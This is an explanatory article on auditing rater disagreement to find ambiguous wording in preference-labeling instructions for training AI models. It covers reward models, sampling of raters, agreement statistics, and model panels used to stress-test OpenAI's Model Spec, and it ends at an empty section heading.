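# Disagreement audits for finding ambiguous wording in preference labeling instructions

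## What a disagreement audit is

A disagreement audit is a review of the written instructions that people follow when they judge answers from an AI assistant. The auditor collects the cases where judges disagreed, works out why, and rewrites any wording that caused the disagreement. Developers train assistants on these judgments, so a sentence that two careful people understand differently can affect how an assistant behaves.

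### From a comparison to an assistant

The unit of work is a comparison, which consists of one prompt and two candidate responses. A rater reads all three texts and labels which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed two public datasets that show the usual formats. In MultiPref, which holds about 10,000 comparisons, four raters judged each one. They picked a response or declared a tie, and marked whether the winner was significantly or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, which holds about 12,000 comparisons, three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred a preference from the difference between the scores. Both datasets have overlap, meaning that several raters judged the same comparison independently. Overlap is necessary for detecting disagreements, which occurred in over 30 percent of the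 comparisons in these two datasets.

Raters work from instructions, the written text, including examples, that explains how to choose. A clause is a single sentence or rule in that text, and one clause can decide many labels. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked raters which answer they would prefer to receive. Its instructions deliberately avoided presenting more personalization as a good thing. A clause that praised personalization would presumably have produced different labels from the same raters.

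Developers then usually train a reward model on the labels. This is a model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. In the widely used Bradley-Terry method, the scores r_A and r_B of two responses give the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, developers train the assistant to write responses that earn high scores.

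Disagreement among raters tends to get lost in this process. Developers usually take a majority vote over the raters before training, which discards the minority's labels. Even when Zhang and colleagues kept every individual label, their reward models favored one response about as decisively when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization. The course slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025) explain that this method trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and that biases become harder to detect because there is no reward model to inspect.

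### The steps, and the names for them

An audit begins by using a rule stated in advance to identify contested comparisons, where raters chose opposite responses. The auditors sort these by likely cause and then test each suspected cause, since it is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a disagreement. If the wording is the cause, the people responsible for the instructions settle the intended answer (the label they themselves would give) and write a clarification. They often add a boundary example, a worked case close to the limit of what the clarified instruction covers. Finally, they check whether raters using the new text choose the intended answer.

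"Disagreement audit" does not appear to be an established term. Researchers describe the practice, or large parts of it, under other names and mostly for other labeling tasks. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) describes a long-standing version at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets. Trusted annotators there label part of the data, review corner cases and disagreements against the guidelines, agree on how to resolve them, update the guidelines and start again. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld) treats much the same loop as part of "task design" for crowdsourced labeling.

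*Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) compared experts with crowd workers on biomedical sentences and includes a section headed "disagreement analysis". One sentence described stopping an anticoagulant before dental surgery, "which can result in thromboembolism". The experts had rejected a relation between the drug and the disorder; the crowd accepted one, with very low agreement. The researchers judged this case ambiguous under the guidelines. In other cases, they found that the experts had made mistakes, which rewriting the guidelines would not fix.

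Two papers from 2026 use other names. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses the term codebook revision for a process applied to coding utterances. A language model receives cases on which other models disagreed and must explain why the current wording permits both readings. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) uses "discrepancy analysis" for comparing a model's labels of disease names with reference labels and revising the guidelines where the largest group of mismatches lies. This is closely related to a preference audit but not the same, because the reference labels already supply the right answers, while in a preference audit somebody still has to decide them.

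The third name is guideline refinement, used in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026). The researchers used about 50 pilot samples to find missing rules, revised the guidelines, and only then had five people label each item. They took the remaining disagreement to be meaningful because all five people gave different labels in only about 1 percent of cases. This inference is weak because a clause with two readings would split five people between two labels, such as three to two, and would hardly ever produce five different labels. The 1 percent figure therefore cannot rule out unclear wording.

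### From noise to information

Annotation research long treated disagreement as a sign of poor work, to be reduced by training annotators or settled by majority vote. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued from medical relation labeling that it is "not noise but signal". Their annotators all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed on one that mentioned DDT being used against the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were scarce, so the disagreement helped identify the vaguer sentence. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a shared name for plausible differences between labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank divided the field into researchers who resolve variation, by majority vote or by discarding disputed items, and those who train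 models on it, and found that combining labels into one was still the most common practice. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) then examined what both groups assume about the causes of disagreement. However, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that prevailing practice still treats disagreement as technical noise. They also report that paid annotators hide their own judgment for fear of having their work rejected, so a low rate of disagreement is poor evidence that instructions are clear.

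This history includes an objection to auditing. Aroyo and Welty list "Detailed Guidelines Help" among their seven myths of annotation. They found that more precise guidelines eliminated disagreement but did not raise quality, because annotators had to make choices they might not have believed in. Their example comes from a 2002 information-extraction project whose guidelines required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Annotators therefore had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos of the capital as locating her in the capital, which raised agreement but made the label worse.

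The objection is weaker for preference labels in one respect. Instructions for raters partly state a policy, and a developer may legitimately decide, for example, how long its assistant's answers should be. Raters may then disagree because the instructions didn't convey the answer the developer intended. But if raters understood the policy and disagree about what is good, a stricter clause does exactly what Aroyo and Welty complain of. Auditors who rewrite the instructions without first checking why raters disagreed will do this without noticing.

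### The necklace comparison

The running example is a MultiPref item with the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response has 356 words and gives a numbered list of factors to consider, including style. The other has 53 words and answers that it depends on personal preference. MultiPref's raters disagreed on this comparison, and Zhang and colleagues classified it under verbosity.

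Now suppose that the raters had worked from this clause, which is invented for illustration and does not come from MultiPref:

> Prefer the more helpful response, and do not reward unnecessary detail.

The difficulty lies in the word "unnecessary", since detail can only be unnecessary for some purpose. On the narrow reading, the purpose is to answer the question as asked. The person asked about gold or silver, and a list of factors goes well beyond that, so the 53-word response is better. On the broad reading, the purpose is to help the person choose a present. Someone who asks a stranger about metals probably hasn't thought about the recipient's style, so the list is the useful part and the 356-word response is better. Neither rater has been careless, and they may agree about how a good assistant behaves.

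A label such as "verbosity" records how the responses differ, but not why the raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in their data to raters' individual preferences, which is surely right for many comparisons. But they assigned causes by examining the comparisons, and this can't separate a preference for short answers from a narrow reading of "unnecessary", because both produce the same labels.

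### Four causes of a split

Published schemes classify the causes of disagreement differently. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers toxicity labeling, groups them by whether they come from the rater, the comment or an unclear task description. Four causes are enough for an audit of preference instructions, because each calls for a different response.

Unclear wording is the cause of a disagreement when raters interpret the instructions differently, or when the instructions contain no rule for the case. In the necklace comparison, for example, the two raters would have chosen the same response if the invented clause had specified what the detail must be necessary for.

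A disagreement comes from a value difference when raters read the instructions the same way but want different things from a response. Another MultiPref prompt asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Two raters can agree that the better poem should win but prefer different poems. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats this kind of disagreement as signal, which is worth keeping for training and evaluation, and distinguishes it from noise, which better labeling methods can reduce.

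Rater error occurs when a rater misreads, hurries or misses something and would change the label on a second look. For example, a rater might skim the long necklace answer and mistake its list for a catalogue of products. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and some of the reversals must be near-ties rather than mistakes. But if one person reverses about a third of the time under unchanged instructions, a single split between two people is weak evidence about the wording.

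In a hard comparison, the instructions determine the answer, but finding it takes knowledge or checking that the raters lack. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt is about finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes rather than finding generators. Under any instructions that rank correct answers above wrong ones, this error counts against the response, but a rater who doesn't know the mathematics can only go by how confident the response sounds.

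### Ambiguity lies between the item and the instructions

Hard comparisons and unclear wording are difficult to tell apart because both confuse raters and divide their labels. According to Pradhan and colleagues, a sufficiently expert annotator knows the answer to a difficult item, but with an ambiguous one, "it would be unclear even to an expert what to do". They define ambiguity as an interaction between data instances and annotation guidelines, so an ambiguous item is a corner case of a particular set of guidelines.

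Their example is an image-labeling task with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" A zoologist can tell a wolf from a husky in a poor photograph, so that photograph is difficult rather than ambiguous. But knowing zoology doesn't help decide whether a wax model of a dog counts, because that depends on who wants the labels. A company building self-driving cars cares about animals to avoid, while a shopping site may want toy dogs included. Similarly, in the necklace comparison, a jeweler knows more than the raters about gold and silver but has no better idea of what "unnecessary" means in the clause.

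Better-qualified raters would help with the number theory question but not with the necklace. A majority vote wouldn't settle the necklace either, because, as Pradhan and colleagues point out, voting identifies the majority's interpretation, which may not be the one the people commissioning the labels wanted. For image labeling, they tested a different remedy: crowd workers search for ambiguous examples, and the intended labels for those examples are added to the instructions.

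Some researchers attribute part of the ambiguity to the item alone. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), on language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), distinguishes sentences that are themselves ambiguous from guidelines that fail to cover an edge case, and treats the latter as a design flaw that clearer instructions can often fix. This distinction is less fixed when raters compare responses, because instructions can settle how to judge responses to a vague prompt. For example, a HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", PostgreSQL being a database program. One response describes itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. The prompt is vague under any instructions, but if a developer added a clause saying that a response to such a request should behave as the program would, raters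 would have grounds to choose the second response.

Proofreading the instructions on their own will therefore miss ambiguous clauses. "Do not reward unnecessary detail" causes no trouble when the longer response merely repeats itself, and a reviewer could approve the sentence after a hundred comparisons of that kind. The ambiguity becomes visible only in a comparison like the necklace example. Auditors look for such cases among the comparisons raters disagree on, but these reveal only the readings that divide people. If every rater adopted the narrow reading while the developer meant the broad one, the labels would match perfectly, and auditors who looked only at disagreements would find nothing to correct.

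## Finding the contested comparisons in the labels

Overlap helps an auditor only if the dataset keeps each rater's label, and existing datasets often lack either overlap or individual labels. For *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted preference data in which two groups of raters had judged the same items, and had to reject two of the four datasets considered. PRISM gives each conversation to a single participant, and the public release of HelpSteer2 has combined scores with no record of who gave them. Developers who want to audit their instructions therefore have to plan for overlap and individual labels before labeling starts.

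### How many raters per comparison

A few raters can easily mislead a developer about what raters in general would choose. Suppose 80 percent of all potential raters would choose response A. Three raters picked at random would all agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so they would split 48 percent of the time. If raters in general were evenly divided, three of them would still all agree 25 percent of the time. An audit that flags any split among three raters would therefore flag nearly half of the comparisons with an 80 percent majority and miss a quarter of the evenly divided ones.

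| Raters | Chance that an 80–20 comparison splits | Chance that a 50–50 comparison looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 48% | 25% |
| 4 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |

Adding raters makes it less likely that a divisive comparison goes unnoticed, but more likely that a clear one has a lone dissenter. With five raters, it therefore makes sense to look at the size of the minority instead of counting every split. A 3–2 vote occurs in 25.6 percent of 80–20 comparisons and 62.5 percent of 50–50 ones. This difference helps identify divisive comparisons, but clear ones may be far more common. If a batch had 900 comparisons that split raters 80–20 and 100 that split them evenly, about 230 of the first group and 63 of the second would produce a 3–2 vote, so nearly four in five 3–2 votes would come from comparisons on which a large majority of raters agrees.

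*Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the general formula. If a share p of all raters prefers one response, the share who prefer it in a random sample of m raters has variance p(1 − p)/m. When raters are evenly divided, the standard error is 22 percentage points with 5 raters, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of a set of items on which only three of five earlier raters had chosen the majority label. The items came from two language inference datasets, and the possible labels were definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The majority label changed for 25 percent of the items from one dataset and 32 percent from the other.

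Two of their items started with the same vote, three for "definitely correct" and two for "neither", so an auditor who saw only those votes could not have told them apart. One item pairs a scene of a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise with the statement that the person is "falling to safety", and the new raters split 50–50 on it. The other pairs a scene of a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music, and 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neither", against the old majority. Chance may not explain all of these changes, because the new raters also had to pass a test and worked from different instructions.

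Items with unanimous votes can also be contested. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) included 12 items on which five earlier raters had all agreed, as a check for inattentive workers. At least ten new raters labeled each item, and their labels varied systematically, with legitimate reasons given. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) describes one such item, in which a museum displays the original wax models of some river gods and the statement claims that thousands of people come to see them. The new labels were 73 percent "neutral" and 23 percent "entailment", which some raters chose because museums generally draw crowds. Letting these raters choose more than one label made variation easier to express. Unanimity among five raters is still informative. In a pilot by Nie and colleagues,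 previously unanimous items showed far less disagreement among 50 new raters than items with 3–2 votes showed among 100.

There is no agreed number of raters for an audit. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people marking objects in images and found steep gains from the first few raters but little beyond six to eight. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) estimated how polarized groups of annotators were and found little improvement beyond about 20 per item. An audit can usually use fewer raters per comparison because it examines clauses in the instructions rather than individual comparisons. If thirty comparisons depend on the same clause and five raters label each one, the audit has 150 labels about that clause, even though each vote alone is unreliable.

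Another option is to add raters where the first ones disagree. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three raters and recruited two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Samples averaged 3.41 raters, which implies that roughly a fifth got the extra pair. This method directs the extra ratings to comparisons with known disagreement, but a divisive comparison gets no extra raters if the first three happen to agree.

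### Overlapping everything or a random part

Collecting several labels for the same comparison is expensive, and for other purposes it can be a poor use of money. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, rating each document once ranked systems more stably than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that the better choice depends on the metric. More items are better for counting which system wins more items, while more ratings per item are better for measuring the average size of errors. A developer who only wants a ranking may therefore have good reason to collect one label per comparison, even though single labels can't show where raters disagree.

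The usual compromise is to have several raters label the same random subset of comparisons. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons with one label each. Adding four more labels to 500 randomly chosen comparisons requires 2,000 labels, or 20 percent extra, while adding four to every comparison would require 40,000. But a clause that decides only 1 percent of comparisons will come up about five times in the sample. Auditors who suspect that a rare clause is ambiguous can add comparisons that involve it, as long as they keep these apart from the random sample when they calculate rates.

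Auditors need the random sample as well as the contested comparisons, so they can tell whether what they notice in the contested ones is unusual. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes only in contested comparisons, and often named verbosity. Without coding uncontested comparisons in the same way, they could not tell whether large differences in length are more common where raters split. The random sample also contains comparisons on which every rater adopted the same unintended reading. The people responsible for the instructions can find these by labeling part of the sample themselves. Auditors will also need the random sample to measure improvement, because comparisons picked for low agreement tend to show higher agreement when they are labeled again, even if nobody has changed the instructions.

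It also matters how raters are assigned to the comparisons in the overlap. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that separate sets of raters working on isolated batches introduce batch-specific behavior, which increases the variance of the whole dataset. If one team labels all the coding prompts and another all the gift questions, a difference between the teams will look like a difference between topics. Assigning raters to comparisons at random avoids this.

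### What to record besides the choice

The rater's identity is the most useful thing to keep. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers compared AI-generated graphics on five aspects of their appearance. On every aspect, the pair of designers who disagreed most included the same person. Anyone who saw only the votes might have concluded that all five aspects were poorly defined. The researchers suggest giving such a rater less weight or having the work relabeled, rather than excluding the rater.

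Rater identities can also show whether a split follows the raters' background. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts rated each comparison. Jha found 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. On 9.2 percent of these, the crowd workers and the experts picked opposite winners. Without rater identities, these would appear only as 2–2 votes. But a third of all 2–2 votes would put the crowd workers on one side and the experts on the other by chance, since two of the six ways to split four raters evenly between A and B do so. The 9.2 percent is therefore not direct evidence that experts and crowd workers read the instructions differently.

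Ties and repeat labels matter for a reason that Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, set out mathematically. Suppose raters must choose A or B, their labels are anonymous, and the vote on a comparison comes out even. Every rater may be choosing at random. Or half may firmly prefer A and half B. Or all of them may consider the responses equal and guess, because the form has no tie button. These situations produce identical data, so no analysis can tell them apart. A tie or abstain option shows how many raters had no preference. Repeat labels from the same raters show how much of the disagreement is stable:

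τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same)

Here D_different is the probability that two different raters disagree, D_same is the probability that a rater disagrees with their own earlier label, and τ is what the researchers call persistent disagreement. If everyone chooses at random, both probabilities are 0.5 and τ is 0. If raters split evenly into two camps and never change their labels, D_different is 0.5, D_same is 0, and τ is 1.

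The formula is a helpful way to think about repeated comparisons, although it assumes that raters don't remember their first answer, and Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, participants reversed themselves in 32 percent of repeated comparisons, so different raters would have to disagree clearly more often than that to suggest a stable difference between them. Even then, the difference might come from a lasting preference for short answers rather than from the wording, such as a narrow reading of "unnecessary".

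Raters may differ in how they use a tie option. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters compared pairs for aesthetic quality, and their tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent. Raters who used more ties agreed less with the consensus. The instructions therefore need a rule for when to declare a tie, and that rule can also be ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes an alternative in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. This suits the necklace comparison, where a rater might well think that either response could win depending on what "unnecessary" means. A tie would incorrectly record that the rater judged the two responses equally good.

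Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer helps auditors separate serious splits from near-ties. Asking for a short reason and the clause they relied on is more directly useful. If a rater chose the 53-word necklace answer and cites the clause on detail, the auditor can start with that clause. But reasons cost more to collect. The language-inference study that collected explanations paid $0.60 per item, while Nie and colleagues paid up to $0.50 for ten items without them. Auditors can limit the cost by asking for reasons only in the overlap sample.

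Recording the order in which the responses appeared and the time taken requires little effort and helps to detect rater error, but both need careful interpretation. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that raters preferred the first response in 43 percent of cases and the second in 37 percent. They attributed the imbalance to quality rather than order, because the first responses had also scored somewhat higher when the same raters judged each response separately. Nie and colleagues found that average times varied a great deal because some workers took breaks, and considered medians more reliable.

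### Scoring the votes and setting the rule

With five raters and no ties, a vote can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Two common scores rank these splits by how much the raters disagree. Vote entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of raters who chose option i. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the raters split evenly between two options. The share of opposing pairs is the proportion of rater pairs in which the two raters chose opposite responses. Five raters form ten pairs, and a 3–2 vote puts six of those pairs (3 × 2) in opposition.

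| Vote | Vote entropy | Share of opposing pairs | Frequency if 80–20 | Frequency if 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 41.6% | 31.3% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 25.6% | 62.5% |

The scores put these votes in the same order but treat ties differently. If two raters choose A, two declare a tie and one chooses B, the entropy is 1.52, well above that of a 3–2 vote, because entropy counts a tie as a third option. The share of opposing pairs is only 0.2. Opposing pairs are usually the better guide for an audit of preference instructions, since disagreement between A and B most clearly needs an explanation.

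The share of opposing pairs is also the better score when the number of raters varies. Averaged over many comparisons, it estimates the probability that two random raters disagree, whether there are three raters or five, while average entropy tends to rise as raters are added. For a single comparison, neither score is safe to compare across different numbers of raters. For example, a 2–1 vote scores 0.67 on opposing pairs, higher than a 3–2 vote, though it is weaker evidence that raters are evenly divided.

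Whatever score they use, auditors should fix the rule for "contested" before they see the results, because a seemingly small decision can change them substantially. Jha found that the share of MultiPref comparisons with opposite expert and crowd winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on the rule used to assign a joint label when two crowd workers or two experts disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues selected every comparison on which raters disagreed about which response was better, then removed those where all the labels were ties or slight preferences. This left about 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, where raters scored each response separately, the researchers treated a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. They also defined a stricter group, in which each response had at least one rater who significantly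 preferred it. This group contained 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2.

MultiPref has more disagreement by one rule, and HelpSteer2 has more by the other. The label formats may explain part of this, since a 2-point gap between separate scores isn't necessarily the same judgment as "significantly better". The number of raters also matters, because HelpSteer2 added raters where the first ones disagreed, which gave those comparisons more chances to receive strong opposing labels. The 39 and 24 percent figures therefore don't measure how often instructions fail, and they aren't comparable as rates of controversy.

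### Why kappa and alpha cannot locate a faulty clause

Labeling projects usually report agreement as one number for the whole dataset. Cohen's kappa compares two raters and corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two raters agree on 70 percent of comparisons. If each chooses the longer response half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.4. If each chooses it 80 percent of the time, chance agreement rises to 68 percent and kappa falls to 0.06. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low.

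Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. Unlike a correlation, it also falls when raters use the scale differently. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emotionally expressive text from language models, had three raters whose average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Their ratings correlated at about 0.17, which the researchers at first described as low but positive agreement. Alpha was 0.014, practically zero. In an audit, low alpha in such a case may mean that the instructions don't explain what each point on the scale stands for.

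Neither coefficient identifies which comparisons are contested. In an invented set of 1,000 comparisons, raters agree 90 percent of the time, except on 30 comparisons affected by one faulty clause, where agreement is at the chance level of 50 percent. Kappa is about 0.78. Fixing the clause perfectly would raise kappa to 0.80, a change that could easily pass for noise, even though the reward model had been getting arbitrary labels for all 30 comparisons.

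Kappa can also rise without any improvement in the instructions. The HelpSteer2 team kept only the three labels most in agreement for each sample, and in its last processing step removed about 10 percent of the samples because raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues report that this last step raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. Both steps may be sensible for preparing training data, but they delete the cases an auditor needs. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because they worked with the individual labels from before this filtering.

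### Grouping contested comparisons

An ambiguous clause produces a pattern of disagreement across comparisons, so the next step is to group the comparisons by clause. If raters recorded the clause they relied on, auditors can calculate the contested rate for each clause. These records are imperfect because raters may choose first and find a justification afterwards. Comparisons on which raters cite different clauses need their own group, since they may show that two clauses conflict and the instructions don't explain which takes priority.

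An audit can also group comparisons by topic. Wang and colleagues used software to cluster their prompts into about 1,000 topics so they could sample evenly across them. An audit could reuse such clusters, but around 10,000 comparisons would yield only about ten per topic, and with so few, a high contested rate is often due to chance. Broader groups, such as medical questions or creative writing, are more practical.

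Grouping by response feature means sorting comparisons by how the two responses differ, for example in length, format or willingness to comply. It is essential to compare the contested cases with the random sample. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000 comparisons, one response is at least three times as long as the other in 300, and raters split on 120 of these. They split on 140 of the remaining 700. The contested rate is 40 percent with a large length difference and 20 percent without, which is a good reason to examine any clause about detail. An auditor who read only the 260 contested comparisons would know that 46 percent of them had a large length difference, but not that 30 percent of all comparisons did.

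Auditors tend to check the features they already suspect. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find interpretable differences in preference data without naming them beforehand. The method uses sparse autoencoders, neural networks that re-express a model's internal representation of a text as a small number of active features. The paper applies it to seven datasets to learn what raters preferred. An auditor could use it to find which features distinguish contested comparisons from uncontested ones. In any automatic search, some features will appear to matter by chance, so auditors should look for patterns in one half of the overlap sample and check whether they hold in the other.

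It also helps to check which raters disagree. If some raters consistently choose the short response while others consistently choose the long one, the split is probably not due to carelessness. This check requires raters to have seen enough comparisons of the same kind. MultiPref's 189 raters labeled about 225 examples each, while HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters labeled about 75 each.

### Would the same comparisons be contested again?

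All this assumes that whatever makes a comparison contested will still be there the next time it is labeled. Dsouza and Kovatchev give reason for caution. They took 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, each with a conversation and two responses, and recruited 33 raters from a graduate course. Two raters judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or they chose neither. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions generic, asking about "quality" without explaining how to interpret it.

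Overall agreement was similar, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for direct comparison, but the disagreements were often on different items. The researchers called an item ambiguous when its two labels were at least 3 points apart, which applied to 9.8 percent of the separate scores and 13 percent of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and the size of an item's disagreement in one format correlated at about 0.2 with its size in the other. The researchers concluded that the difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items.

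The result is good evidence against treating low agreement as a fixed property of an item, but it doesn't show how much the format contributed. With two raters per item, a 3-point disagreement may come from one odd judgment, which wouldn't reliably recur even if the task stayed the same. The study didn't repeat either format to measure this effect, but its other results suggest that it was considerable. The same rater made the same choice in both formats in 60 percent of cases, while two different raters agreed in 54 percent of cases with separate scores and 59 percent with direct comparison. The overlap of 0.25 is low, but randomly chosen sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 0.11 to 0.16.

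The generic instructions also matter because, when nobody has defined "quality", raters can apply a different standard to each item and in each format, and no particular clause causes the same split twice. A specific but ambiguous clause might produce more stable disagreements, because raters who each keep to one reading would split on the same comparisons whenever the clause decides them. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not test this. Until someone does, it is safer to collect overlap labels with the same format and instructions that raters use for the real data. Splits from another format or from a panel of language models can suggest where to look, but they can't show where these raters will disagree.

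## Using language models to search the instructions for unclear clauses

Overlap labels reveal disagreement only after a developer has paid for them. Language models allow a cheaper search beforehand. An auditor gives several models, together called a model panel, the same instructions and comparisons, asks each model which response the instructions favor and which clause decides it, and counts the disagreements for each clause. If the models keep disagreeing on comparisons that depend on one clause, that clause may have more than one reading. This search needs no human labels, so a developer can test a draft before raters use it and again after each edit.

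In the necklace comparison, one model might take the narrow reading of "unnecessary detail" and choose the short response, while another takes the broad reading and chooses the long one. Their explanations would give the auditor both readings. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, so the auditor would need to check the explanations before treating them as findings.

### A stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec

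In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for faults in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec covers how a model should respond rather than how raters should choose, but developers also use such documents to produce training signals.

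The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a user request for each pair, designed to force a trade-off between the two values. The models then rewrote each request to lean heavily towards one value or the other. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 percent on IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed generations, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios. They considered about 300,000 of these distinct enough to draw different responses.

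Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for extreme opposition to the value to 6 for extreme support, and a model then matched the twelve actual responses to the scale. Disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

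The researchers counted disagreement as high when D was at least 1.5. If six models score 2 on a value and the other six score 5, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. Any scenario that meets this threshold has two models at least 3 points apart, which is half the scale.

The researchers next applied the text of the Model Spec for the first time. They gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each model grade responses from five OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response counted as flagged if most graders called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The results below come from 1,000 scenarios of each type.

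| Scenarios | All five responses passed | Some passed, some flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Graders flagged all five responses in 0.7 percent of the sampled scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed least, and in 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. The researchers reason that a clear text should permit at least one of five very different responses, so if graders flag all five, the problem is probably in the text. In some of these scenarios, fulfilling the request conflicted with a safety restriction, while refusing conflicted with the clause "assume best intentions".

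The middle column weakens the inference from disagreement to faulty text. In 77 percent of the scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed, the graders passed some responses and flagged others. In those scenarios the text, at least as the graders read it, did distinguish good responses from bad ones, and some models hadn't followed it. The rise from 1.1 to 5.1 percent in scenarios with all five responses flagged also looks smaller after allowing for the general rise in flagged responses. Among scenarios with at least one flagged response, all five were flagged in 4.6 percent of the random scenarios and 6.2 percent of those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models. Disagreement therefore predicts that some response will break the rules much better than it predicts that the rules are impossible to follow. However, all five responses should be flagged less often when responses vary more,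 so even an unchanged share would be some evidence of conflicting clauses.

The scenarios in which every response passed may be more relevant to preference labels. One user wanted instructions for building self-defense tools. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The graders found all the responses compliant. A document that only separates permitted from forbidden responses doesn't need to rank these refusals, but raters have to choose between two permitted responses, so their instructions need a clause specifying which refusal is better.

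### Clauses that the graders read differently

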